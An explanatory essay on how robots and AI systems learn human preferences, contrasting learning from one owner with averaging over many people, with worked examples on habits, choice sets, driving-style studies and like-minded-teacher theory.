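# Learning preferences from one person or from many people, and the risk of over-fitting a robot to one human

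## What it means to learn preferences from one person or from many

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do, choose or say, so programmers don't have to write its goals by hand. Chatbots, recommendation feeds and robots all depend on it. Someone has to decide whether the system learns from the one person it serves, a whole population, or both.

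A household robot that tidies and cooks for a single owner is a concrete example of the choice between learning preferences from one person and learning them from many. Such a robot is no longer purely imaginary. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that offers humanoid robots as a home cleaning service, though experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

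A household robot should presumably learn its owner's preferences, since people want different things. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* that one person may want mugs by the kettle and another may want them in a cabinet. But owners also burn onions and leave pans in the sink for days, and a robot that took all of this for the owner's wishes would serve the owner poorly. Data from many other households would correct much of that, but it would also teach the robot the preferences of an average household, which may differ from those of the one it works in.

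### Reward functions and how a machine learns one

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it. Economists call much the same thing a utility function. For a tidy room, Fashae and colleagues wrote the number as a weighted sum:

R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

X is an arrangement of objects, and each f scores it from 0 to 1 on one quality: whether items fit the space, whether things used daily are within reach, whether things that go together sit together, and whether items are where most people would look for them. The weights w belong to one person. Fashae and colleagues asked 63 people to arrange rooms on a screen and answer a questionnaire about their reasons. A planning program then used the participants' weights to search for the arrangement with the highest total, so two owners with different weights get different kitchens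 from the same program.

Most owners will not fill in a questionnaire about every chore, so the robot needs other evidence of their preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine finds behaviour that scores well. Inferring the reward function helps the robot apply what it has learned in new settings. A robot that has learned what its owner's movements were for can get the same result by other means in a new kitchen, where a robot that only copies movements would have nothing to copy.

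Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell picked the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

Demonstrations also don't help with tasks that people cannot perform themselves. Pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options, are easier to provide and have become the most common kind of preference data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and game-playing programs, and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. About an hour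 of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which a reward function seems hard to write by hand.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the noisy-rational model: people choose better options more often, with random slips. For two options A and B it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

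P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the reward function, and only the difference between r(A) and r(B) matters. If the options are equally good, the person picks A half the time. If A is better by one unit, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by three units, 95%. The learning program adjusts r until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however much better one option is.

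The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula as a "useful approximation" that often works well. That seems fair, but the formula doesn't account for mistakes that all go in the same direction.

### What a person does, what that person wants, and what people want

The robot might be learning any of three things that are easily confused. It could learn to predict what its owner does, which is to leave the pans in the sink until Sunday. It could learn what the owner wants, in the sense of what they would endorse having, such as clean pans. Or it could learn what people in general want, which probably also includes clean pans but may well differ from what the owner wants for mugs.

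Experiments usually measure how well behaviour is predicted, because experimenters can check that. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose again in 13 new pairs. A language model that received no information about the person matched 65% of the later choices. It matched 71% with the person's written instructions and 74% with the 13 earlier choices. A general idea of how people choose therefore accounted for much of the accuracy, partly because two of the 13 pairs were easy, and the person's own choices added nine percentage points.

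But that score measures how often the predictions matched people's choices. Three-quarters of the subjects reversed themselves at least once between pairs that standard economic theory treats as equivalent, and the predictions were worse for those who did so more often. We cannot tell from the score whether those reversals were mistakes or reflected something the subjects cared about.

More observation alone cannot separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes the person's biases. Even if a machine knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, the behaviour would fit a person who wants something and pursues it sensibly, a person who wants the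 exact opposite and gets everything backwards, and a person who wants nothing and acts by rote. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because the backwards person is about as simple to describe as the sensible one, and the rote person is simpler still. Some assumption about how people err has to come from outside the data. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that humans must share such assumptions.

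A robot can use other people's preferences to guess its owner's. If nearly everyone prefers clean pans, the owner probably does too. How well this works depends on the preference. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 adults where they keep 15 everyday objects and used the answers to build a model of object placement. People keep their toothbrushes in much the same place whatever their personality, so a robot can guess where a stranger's toothbrush is with some confidence, but different kinds of people keep their phone chargers in different rooms.

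Chatbot training often aims at people in general by default, because developers pool raters' comparisons anonymously. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) examines the consequences of this practice. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025) dispute that it is harmless. In the *Conclusion* of their Stanford textbook, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, they call the differences between groups of people "not noise to be averaged away but signal to be respected". Some differences do reflect what people prefer, but others reflect only the mistakes they make, so it helps to have separate symbols for the two.

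### Notation

Suppose that a want is a single number, such as the room temperature that a person would endorse having. Each time the robot observes that person, it records

observation = θ + b + noise

where θ is the want, b is the habit and the noise is chance. Take an owner who would be happiest at 20 degrees but always turns the dial to about 22, having once lived in a draughty flat. For this owner θ is 20 and b is +2, and on a given day the dial may stand at 21.5 or 23.

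| Symbol | Meaning | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| θ | want: what the person would endorse having | mean μ and variance τ² across people |
| b | habit: a steady gap between what the person does and what the person wants | mean b̄ and variance κ² across people |
| noise | chance differences between one observation and the next | mean zero, variance σ² |
| m | number of observations of each person | |
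| n | number of people | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so τ² is larger where people's preferences differ more. If everybody's habits lean the same way, b̄ is not zero. A robot might learn what the owner typically does (θ + b), what the owner wants (θ), or what people in general want (μ).

"Habit" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech, because a routine that the owner would endorse belongs to θ. Fashae and colleagues count keeping everyday things within reach among people's reasons for an arrangement, and an owner who drinks tea all day does want the mugs by the kettle. A lasting circumstance, such as a sticking cupboard door that keeps the mugs out on the counter, acts like a habit for as long as it lasts. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026), which presents a method for tidying robots, notes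 that users commonly have quirks that "defy common sense". The robot does not know whether a given quirk belongs to θ or to b.

All of this simplifies real preferences, which concern many things at once, depend on one another and change. Still, one number per person can predict many of their choices. Ellis and Huang also fitted a noisy-rational model that described each subject only by their attitude to risk, and it matched 75% of the later choices, doing as well as the language model.

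### Over-fitting, in general and to one person

In machine learning, over-fitting means that a model fits chance patterns in its training data and so does worse on new data. For example, a wiggly curve can pass through every point of a noisy graph and miss the next point badly. Researchers usually check for over-fitting by holding some data back from training. Christiano and colleagues held back a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of their comparisons when training each reward predictor. They tuned a penalty on large parameters to keep the error on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the rest.

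Over-fitting to one person is broader than ordinary over-fitting. The robot mistakes a person's chance behaviour, habits or circumstances for wants, and so serves that person worse in new situations. Ordinary over-fitting involves only the chance behaviour, as when the owner eats toast three mornings running and the robot orders five loaves. Li and colleagues warn that a robot risks this kind of "overfitting noise" if it personalises aggressively where behaviour is stable and shared by everyone.

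Testing a robot on held-back data does not catch errors that its owner makes consistently. If the owner sets the dial two degrees too high every day, the held-back days contain the same error, and the robot passes the test even though it has learned a habit rather than a preference.

### One robot and one human

Much of the theory behind such robots modelled only one person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses two problems with plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches its owner in the morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, but it should not pursue coffee for itself. Second, an owner who knows that the robot is watching can teach it more by explaining the steps and showing where the spare supplies are than by making coffee efficiently. The paper therefore describes the situation as a game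 between a human and a robot, who both receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's θ, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and revises it as the two of them act.

An example with paperclips and staples shows why teaching matters. The human makes two items, in any mix of the two kinds, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. A human with θ = 0.52 is nearly indifferent between them, but acting alone would make two paperclips. A robot that interprets this as ordinary efficient behaviour learns only that θ is above 0.5. If every value was equally likely at the start, its best estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. The human could instead have made one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips. A robot that interpreted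 the mixture as near-indifference would then have made 50 of each, worth 50.

In the thermostat notation, this game has a θ but no b, and n is 1. The human may teach the robot and is assumed to have no bad habits. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later relaxed that assumption in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Other people can affect the game only through the robot's starting distribution over θ, which the theory takes as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned an extension worth considering, in which the game includes several humans whose aims may compete.

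Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, acknowledged the limits of θ in a second podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019). He said that the theory is "not an accurate model of the world" and that he does not claim to know what human preferences really are. The theory assumes fixed preferences to make a related problem tractable.

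His first interview bears more directly on the choice between one person and many. The Future of Life Institute published it in April 2018 as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He spoke of the "one robot one human model of the world" and said he was still trying to grasp its possibilities. Asked how a machine might learn values, he suggested imitating the way children acquire morals. One person would act as the system's guardian, and the system would align with that person and then extend their beliefs and preferences. He wanted to build in as few assumptions as possible about how the guardian's behaviour relates to the right thing to do. More assumptions make learning faster, he said, but they also make the system likelier to get something wrong and be unable to recover.

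Later in the same conversation, the interviewer, Lucas Perry, raised the idea of training systems on data from different cultures. Hadfield-Menell pushed back, saying that a machine should work out and respond to the norms of the "multiple overlapping communities that you find yourself in", much as a person behaves one way at work and another around children. Perry then brought up slavery and factory farming, and asked whether a powerful machine that matched the morality of its day would amplify whatever was wrong with it. Hadfield-Menell recognised this as the worry about "mistakenly locking in the wrong values". He thought that a continuing, messy process of adjustment was less prone to this than choosing a set of values once and programming it in, but he admitted that he did not know how to handle the machine's own influence on what people come to want.

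He did not reconcile learning from one guardian with learning from communities, and said more than once that he was unsure what the answer looked like. A machine with one guardian is exposed to that guardian's mistakes. Communities can correct mistakes peculiar to one person, but not mistakes shared by a whole society, as in Perry's examples.

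## How a machine over-fits to one person

A robot can over-fit to its owner in four ways. It can draw conclusions from too few observations, treat habits and mistakes as preferences, assume the owner did not want something they were unable to do, or generalise behaviour from one setting to others. More observation of the same kind corrects only the first error and often makes the robot more confident in the others. Data from a new setting, or from a day when circumstances have changed, can help with those.

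### Too few observations

Suppose an owner wants the kitchen knives in the drawer and usually puts them there. Each evening the robot notes where the knives are and compares two hypotheses, "wants drawer" and "wants counter", which start at even odds. It uses the noisy-rational model, with a reward difference of 1 between the better place and the worse one. A noise parameter multiplies this difference, and the higher the parameter, the fewer slips the robot expects. With the parameter set to 1, the robot expects the owner to choose the better place on 73% of evenings.

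Suppose the owner does behave this way and slips at random the other 27% of the time. After one evening, the robot has a 27% chance of favouring the wrong place. After three evenings the chance is 18%, because the owner would have to slip at least twice, and after eleven evenings it is about 5%. More data from the same person reduces this kind of error.

Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, studied an automated car that learns a passenger's preferred driving style by repeatedly asking the passenger to compare styles. Some of the trials are uncomfortable, and the more settings the car can adjust, the harder it is to find a good combination in a limited number of trials. Theiner and colleagues used recordings of human driving to build a virtual passenger, which guided the choice of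 styles to try. In simulation, the car then learned faster and tried fewer unsuitable styles.

### Habits and mistakes read as wants

Now give the owner a habit. They still want the knives in the drawer, but they are tired after supper and leave them on the counter eight evenings in ten. Each evening on the counter multiplies the odds of "wants counter" by 0.731/0.269, which is e, or about 2.72. Each evening in the drawer divides the odds by e. After ten evenings the odds are

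e⁸ / e² = e⁶ ≈ 403 to 1

for the wrong answer. After a hundred evenings they are e⁶⁰, which is about 1 followed by 26 zeros.

If the robot starts with even odds and the owner leaves the knives on the counter on a share p of evenings, the odds for the counter after m evenings are e to the power m(2p − 1). With four lapses in ten evenings, the exponent is negative and the robot settles on the drawer. With six in ten, it settles on the counter. A better starting guess only delays the error. If the robot starts at 1,000 to 1 for the drawer, because most people keep their knives in one, and the owner lapses eight evenings in ten, it still favours the drawer by about 2.5 to 1 after ten evenings. After twenty, it favours the counter by 163 to 1.

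The thermostat from the previous section behaves in the same way. If the robot uses the average of m readings as its estimate of the owner's want, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/m

If the owner's habit is 2 degrees and the daily readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the expected squared error is 6.25 after one reading and 4.25 after nine, and it never falls below 4. More readings from this owner reduce only the noise. Data from other people can also average out habits that differ from person to person.

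In *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, Steinhardt and Evans (2017) describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a noisy-rational model assigns a very high probability to Alice valuing the finished task less than the effort it takes. When she then finishes it, the estimate jumps back roughly to where it started, because the whole sequence fits the model only if her choices are very noisy.

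Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight immediate rewards. Someone with this tendency prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. This model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. It did better because its designers had guessed what kind of mistake she might be making. With the knives, there is no deadline like the one for Alice's paper to expose the error.

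### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from habits

An obvious fix is to give the robot a third hypothesis, that the owner wants the drawer but is too tired to use it on 80% of evenings. This predicts the behaviour very well, but so does "wants counter" if the reward difference is 1.39 instead of 1, because the noisy-rational model then also predicts the counter on 80% of evenings. The two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible run of evenings, so the odds between them stay where the robot first set them, however many evenings it observes.

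This is one case of the general result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. A perfect optimiser always does what its reward function R ranks highest. An anti-optimiser responds to any reward function as the optimiser would respond to its negative. Their backwards person, who wants the opposite of what a sensible person wants, is an anti-optimiser with the reward function −R. The two minus signs cancel, so the backwards person does exactly what the optimiser does with R in every situation. A robot that settled on the backwards description of a tidy owner would conclude that the owner wants a mess and start making one.

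Any reward function fits the person's behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner, so the machine cannot rule any out. Armstrong and Mindermann applied an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under at least one of these reward functions is at least half the worst possible.

They also argue that simplicity cannot settle the matter, measuring it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A description that people would recognise as reasonable probably needs a long program, because it has to include the details of human error. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which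 the right description has the shortest program.

In practice, a designer can rule out the anti-optimiser by assuming that people are at least moderately good at getting what they want. But that assumption doesn't settle where the knives go, because it's ordinary both to like knives on the counter and to be too tired after supper to put them away. The robot could ask the owner, but it would have to assume that the answer reflects what the owner wants better than their behaviour at night does. That seems reasonable for knives, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

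### Learning the biases along with the wants

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a machine could get with weak assumptions of this sort. Instead of telling it which biases people have, they had it learn the biases and the wants together. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That is not enough on its own, since an anti-optimiser can be consistent too, so they tried two extra assumptions:

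- **Some wants are known.** The machine studies how the person behaves in tasks where it knows what they want, learns their biases from those, and allows for the same biases elsewhere. A household robot might learn how forgetful its owner is from how often they leave the gas on, which presumably nobody wants.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The machine knows none of the wants. It starts with a model of a perfect planner and adjusts that model to fit the person's behaviour.

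The people in these experiments were simulated, so Shah and colleagues knew the right answers. Each simulated person moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and a step sometimes went sideways by accident. One person planned perfectly, another saw only nearby rewards, a third was overconfident that steps would go as intended, and a fourth was underconfident. Of the two hyperbolic discounters, one gave in to small rewards along the way, and the other foresaw the temptation and took a detour around it. Six more simulated people planned in the same ways but also made random slips.

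A neural network served as the planner. It received 8,000 demonstrations from each simulated person, and in the version where some wants were known, 7,000 of these came with the reward function. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred reward function by working out the best behaviour for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that behaviour earned.

| What the machine assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
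|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person is noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| The person is close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Some wants are known, with biases to be learned | 89.5% |
| The person is consistent, with biases to be learned | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Without either extra assumption, the score was close to zero, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

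The neural network planned imperfectly, which lowered its score considerably. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network that had learned from known wants. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but their full results support a narrower conclusion. The exact program did best for all six people who made no random slips, but scored only 8.7% for the overconfident person who did. Its average over all twelve people was 71.9%, well below both of the methods that learned biases with an extra assumption.

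The experiment is also an easy test of habits. Even the machine that assumed perfect planning scored between 83% and 88% for each of the six people without slips, whether or not they had a bias. Shah and colleagues suspected this was because most of them still ended up at the best square, which showed what they wanted. The tired owner's knives end up in the wrong place, so I would not expect the same method to do as well with that owner without a task that reveals the tiredness.

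Later work found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the machine has the right model of the irrationality. *Human irrationality* illustrates this with a person standing near a hole.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which reward they want. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward.

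People who are still learning can be informative too. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, described a choice between two actions that each produce an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, but a newcomer who gets an apple and then repeats the action has shown that they like apples. A machine can only infer this if it models the person as a learner. In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, a machine that treated a learner's behaviour as settled gave the right reward function a probability that stayed barely above the 4% expected from random guessing. Allowing for learning usually worked well, even when the machine's model of the learning process was wrong in some details.

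Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2019 experiments, later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he had come to see the noisy-rational model as a fairly reasonable default, but still expected it to go wrong where people make systematic mistakes. He said that explaining such a mistake as noise is like assuming that the person flips a coin each time and it always comes up tails. The model is therefore more likely to infer that the person wanted the bad outcome.

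### Limits of ability or circumstance read as wants

Suppose that tiredness had nothing to do with the knives, and that the drawer was jammed on the eight evenings when the knives stayed out. A robot that doesn't know this still computes odds of 403 to 1 that the owner prefers the counter. If it knows about the jam, it ignores those eight evenings, because the owner had to leave the knives out whatever they preferred. The owner used the drawer on the other two evenings, when they had a choice, so the robot correctly favors the drawer at odds of e², or about 7 to 1.

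A person's choice set is the set of options they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot gets this set wrong. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and the shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

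Freedman and colleagues simulated many such errors in grid worlds where the person wanted to avoid lava. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tested, but some errors led to large losses. If the person's best available option is the worst of those the robot thinks they have, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so it badly misjudged what they wanted.

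Missing information has a similar effect. Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If a robot assumes the person knew it was closed, it may infer that they wanted a walk. A program that watches the keystrokes of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords might infer that they like resetting them.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied robot arms for people with disabilities, who often cannot demonstrate what they want. For example, a user tries to teach the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the joystick is so hard to control that even their best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes that the user could have kept the cup level, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

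A robot will inevitably misjudge people's abilities to some extent, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked which way it should err. They proved that a robot that overestimates a person's abilities can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. This favours underestimating, at least when a robot that is confidently wrong does more harm than one that stays unsure.

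Watching someone for longer is a poor way to find out what they can do, because people don't normally demonstrate their worst options. Jonnavittula and Losey considered a user who can either tilt the cup or turn it over. With a noise parameter of 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead generates alternatives by adding small errors to the user's demonstration, removing some of the joystick commands or holding the commands steadier. If these versions spill more coffee than the user did, the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

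In a test of this, ten students taught a robot arm to carry coffee, stack a marker and drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle. The experimenters made each task hard to demonstrate, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved across the table. The robot that generated simpler and similar alternatives came closer to the intended behaviour than one that assumed the students could do anything, and the students preferred it. The study was small, and the students' limits were artificial. The method also assumes that people are trying, so it might infer that a careless user wants something better than they do.

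More data from the same person can correct these errors if the circumstances change. The robot can learn from the first few evenings after somebody repairs the drawer, but another hundred evenings with the drawer jammed would not help.

### Behaviour in one setting extended to others

A robot may correctly learn what its owner wants in one setting but wrongly apply it in another, just as a chatbot may bring up a remembered detail where it doesn't belong. What a robot learns during one period may also mislead it later. Steinhardt and Evans imagined someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks would predict their actions correctly 99% of the time, but a robot that used it to plan their holidays would plan them badly.

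Driving provides the best evidence on this, because a person can be either the driver or a passenger. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want an automated car to drive as they do, as engineers had often assumed. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile track in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers through parts of the track in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

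The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four test drives. Yet on each drive, between 80% and 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own. Between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

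People may want different things as passengers, when they are not in control, or they may drive more aggressively than they would endorse even as drivers, in which case part of the gap is habit. The results fit both explanations, and there may be others. The study was also small, most of the students were under 25, and the simulator did not move, which may have affected their sense of speed. The statistical test treated several choices by the same student as separate data points, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

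Preferences also varied between the test drives, and the gap between preferred and actual style was statistically significant in only two of the four. A robot that had learned how someone wanted to be driven on a motorway might therefore handle city junctions in a way that person disliked.

Later studies mostly had similar results. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found that only some people preferred a style like their own, while most preferred a passive one that adapted to traffic. Only 47% of the participants said they clearly noticed the differences between styles.

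In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove on a motorway in a motion simulator and then adjusted an automated car until they were comfortable with it. The adjusted car drove more slowly and smoothly than the participants had, kept closer to the centre of the lane and left larger gaps. Some of these differences may reflect the car's software more than the participants' preferences, because they could not adjust lane position. However, they could adjust the following distance, and they did not set it to match their own driving.

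Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite studies on both sides of this question and call the research inconclusive. They avoided the problem by having the car learn from drivers' corrections while it controlled its own speed, so the data came from the setting where the car would use it. Earlier research had found that drivers correct the car consistently at a few particular bends but not at every similar bend. Schwager and colleagues therefore changed the car's speed only where a driver had intervened.

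People tend to react late and then overdo it, so the system adjusted drivers' corrections instead of copying them exactly. When a driver pressed a pedal, the system started the change earlier on the next drive and set the new speed halfway between the car's original speed and the driver's. In a simulator study with 43 people, this made drivers more satisfied and reduced how often they intervened.

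The halfway rule limits the effect of a single clumsy correction, but not of one the driver keeps repeating. If a driver always corrects to the same speed, each drive closes half of the remaining gap, and after four drives the car has moved about 94% of the way to that speed. The participants drove the same route repeatedly, so the study does not test what would happen if the system applied what it had learned to a new road.

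## What averaging over many people corrects

A robot cannot tell from one driver's corrections or one owner's thermostat readings that the person always overcorrects. But people's habits differ, so if the robot averages over enough people, the habits that make one home too warm and another too cold largely cancel, leaving only what the habits have in common.

### The arithmetic of a population average

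Suppose the robot's maker has m thermostat readings from each of n people. Averaging each person's readings leaves that person's θ + b, plus noise with variance σ²/m. If wants (variance τ²), habits (variance κ²) and noise are independent of one another, their variances add. Averaging over n independent people then divides the total by n, so the overall average estimates μ + b̄ with variance

(τ² + κ² + σ²/m) / n

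If τ² and κ² are both 1, σ² is 4, and each of 100 people gives four readings, the variance of the average is (1 + 1 + 4/4)/100 = 0.03, and the standard deviation is 0.17 degrees. With only one person, the variance would be 3 and the standard deviation 1.7 degrees.

Adding people reduces the variance more than taking extra readings from the same people. With the same total number of readings, taking one from each of 400 people halves the variance to 0.015, whereas taking all 400 from a single person leaves it at 2.01. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result from a 2008 experiment by Vul and Pashler, who found that averaging different people's guesses helps more than averaging one person's repeated guesses.

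The shared part of the habits, b̄, does not appear in the variance at all. As an estimate of μ, the average has an expected squared error of b̄² + 0.03. If people on average set the dial one degree higher than they would endorse, the error is 1.03 with 100 people and still about 1 with a million. (Even a perfect estimate of μ may be a poor guide to a particular owner's θ, which is the subject of the next section.)

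Choices between two options follow the same pattern. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the share choosing the first option among n randomly chosen people as p(1 − p)/n, where p is that share in the whole population. Suppose everyone wants the knives in the drawer, but a third of owners are too tired to put them there. Two-thirds of homes then have the knives in the drawer, and a robot that follows the majority learns the right preference. If 80% of owners are too tired, most homes have the knives on the counter, and observing more homes makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

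### When people make different mistakes

In 1907, Francis Galton published visitors' guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. The average guess was close to the true weight. According to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, errors cancel like this when people guess independently and their guesses are spread symmetrically around the right answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, measured the effect in chess. They trained models to predict the next move in games between human players rated up to a certain limit. A model that picks moves in proportion to their predicted probability plays like a random player from the data, blunders included. Nearly always picking the most probable move instead amounts to a vote among the players. Weak players blunder in different ways, so no single blunder gets many votes. When moves were picked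 this way, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500.

A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players' moves are less varied. In their data, the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 100 simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts about a fictional world and were wrong about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts gave different wrong answers. But the researchers designed the experts' errors to be independent, and they say that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions.

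Researchers can check whether the vote improved play in chess because games have winners. If a robot puts knives where most owners keep them, there is no similar way to check whether that is the right place.

### Learning from like-minded teachers

A household robot has to average whole ways of doing chores, which is harder than averaging thermostat readings. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) worked out what a machine can learn from many people in this case.

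They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the formula for a tidy room, and that everyone's weights are variations on a common set:

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

Here w* is the common set of weights, wᵢ is teacher i's set, and ηᵢ is a random perturbation, drawn independently for each teacher from the same distribution. Each teacher behaves perfectly according to their own weights. The machine observes each teacher once and tries to perform well as measured by w*. The perturbation includes differences in what people want and in their habits, and the theorem treats all of it as error.

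To justify this, Noothigattu and colleagues borrow an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. People who speak a language share its grammar but make mistakes when distracted or forgetful, and people may likewise share moral rules they follow imperfectly. The analogy seems more plausible for moral rules, such as not hurting people, than for personal preferences, such as where to keep mugs.

The machine learns by feature matching. It adds up how much of each feature a teacher's behaviour produced, counting later steps less, and averages these totals over the teachers. It then looks for behaviour with the same expected totals. Since reward is a weighted sum of the totals, behaviours with equal totals earn equal reward, whatever the weights are. The machine can therefore earn as much reward under the weights w* as the teachers do on average, without knowing w*.

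The paper proves two guarantees:

- **The machine nearly matches the average teacher.** This requires enough teachers and long enough observations. With four features and a discount of 10% per step, the formula asks for about 106,000 teachers to get within 1 point, on a scale from −20 to 20, with 95% probability.
- **The average teacher is nearly optimal if the perturbations are small.** If they follow a normal distribution, the expected loss is at most proportional to their standard deviation times the number of features.

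The first requirement is very cautious. Noothigattu and colleagues used only 50 teachers in the simulations in the full version of the paper, and the machine scored almost the same as the average teacher. One task was to fetch milk from across a room, soothing crying babies on the way without disturbing quiet ones. The common weights were 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The average teacher scored 3.93 when the perturbations had a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.39 when the standard deviation was 1.

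Adding more teachers does not close the gap between the average teacher's behaviour and the best possible behaviour. A small change in someone's weights can send them along a completely different route, and the data always include some people on poor routes. The bound on the gap depends on the average squared perturbation, so a shift shared by all the teachers also raises the bound.

No algorithm can do better in the worst case. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a choice between three options and three possible versions of w*, each of which makes a different option best. Under all three versions, a third of the teachers choose each option, so even infinite data could not distinguish them. Any algorithm must choose at least one option with a probability of a third or less. If that option is the best one, the algorithm does no better than copying a random teacher.

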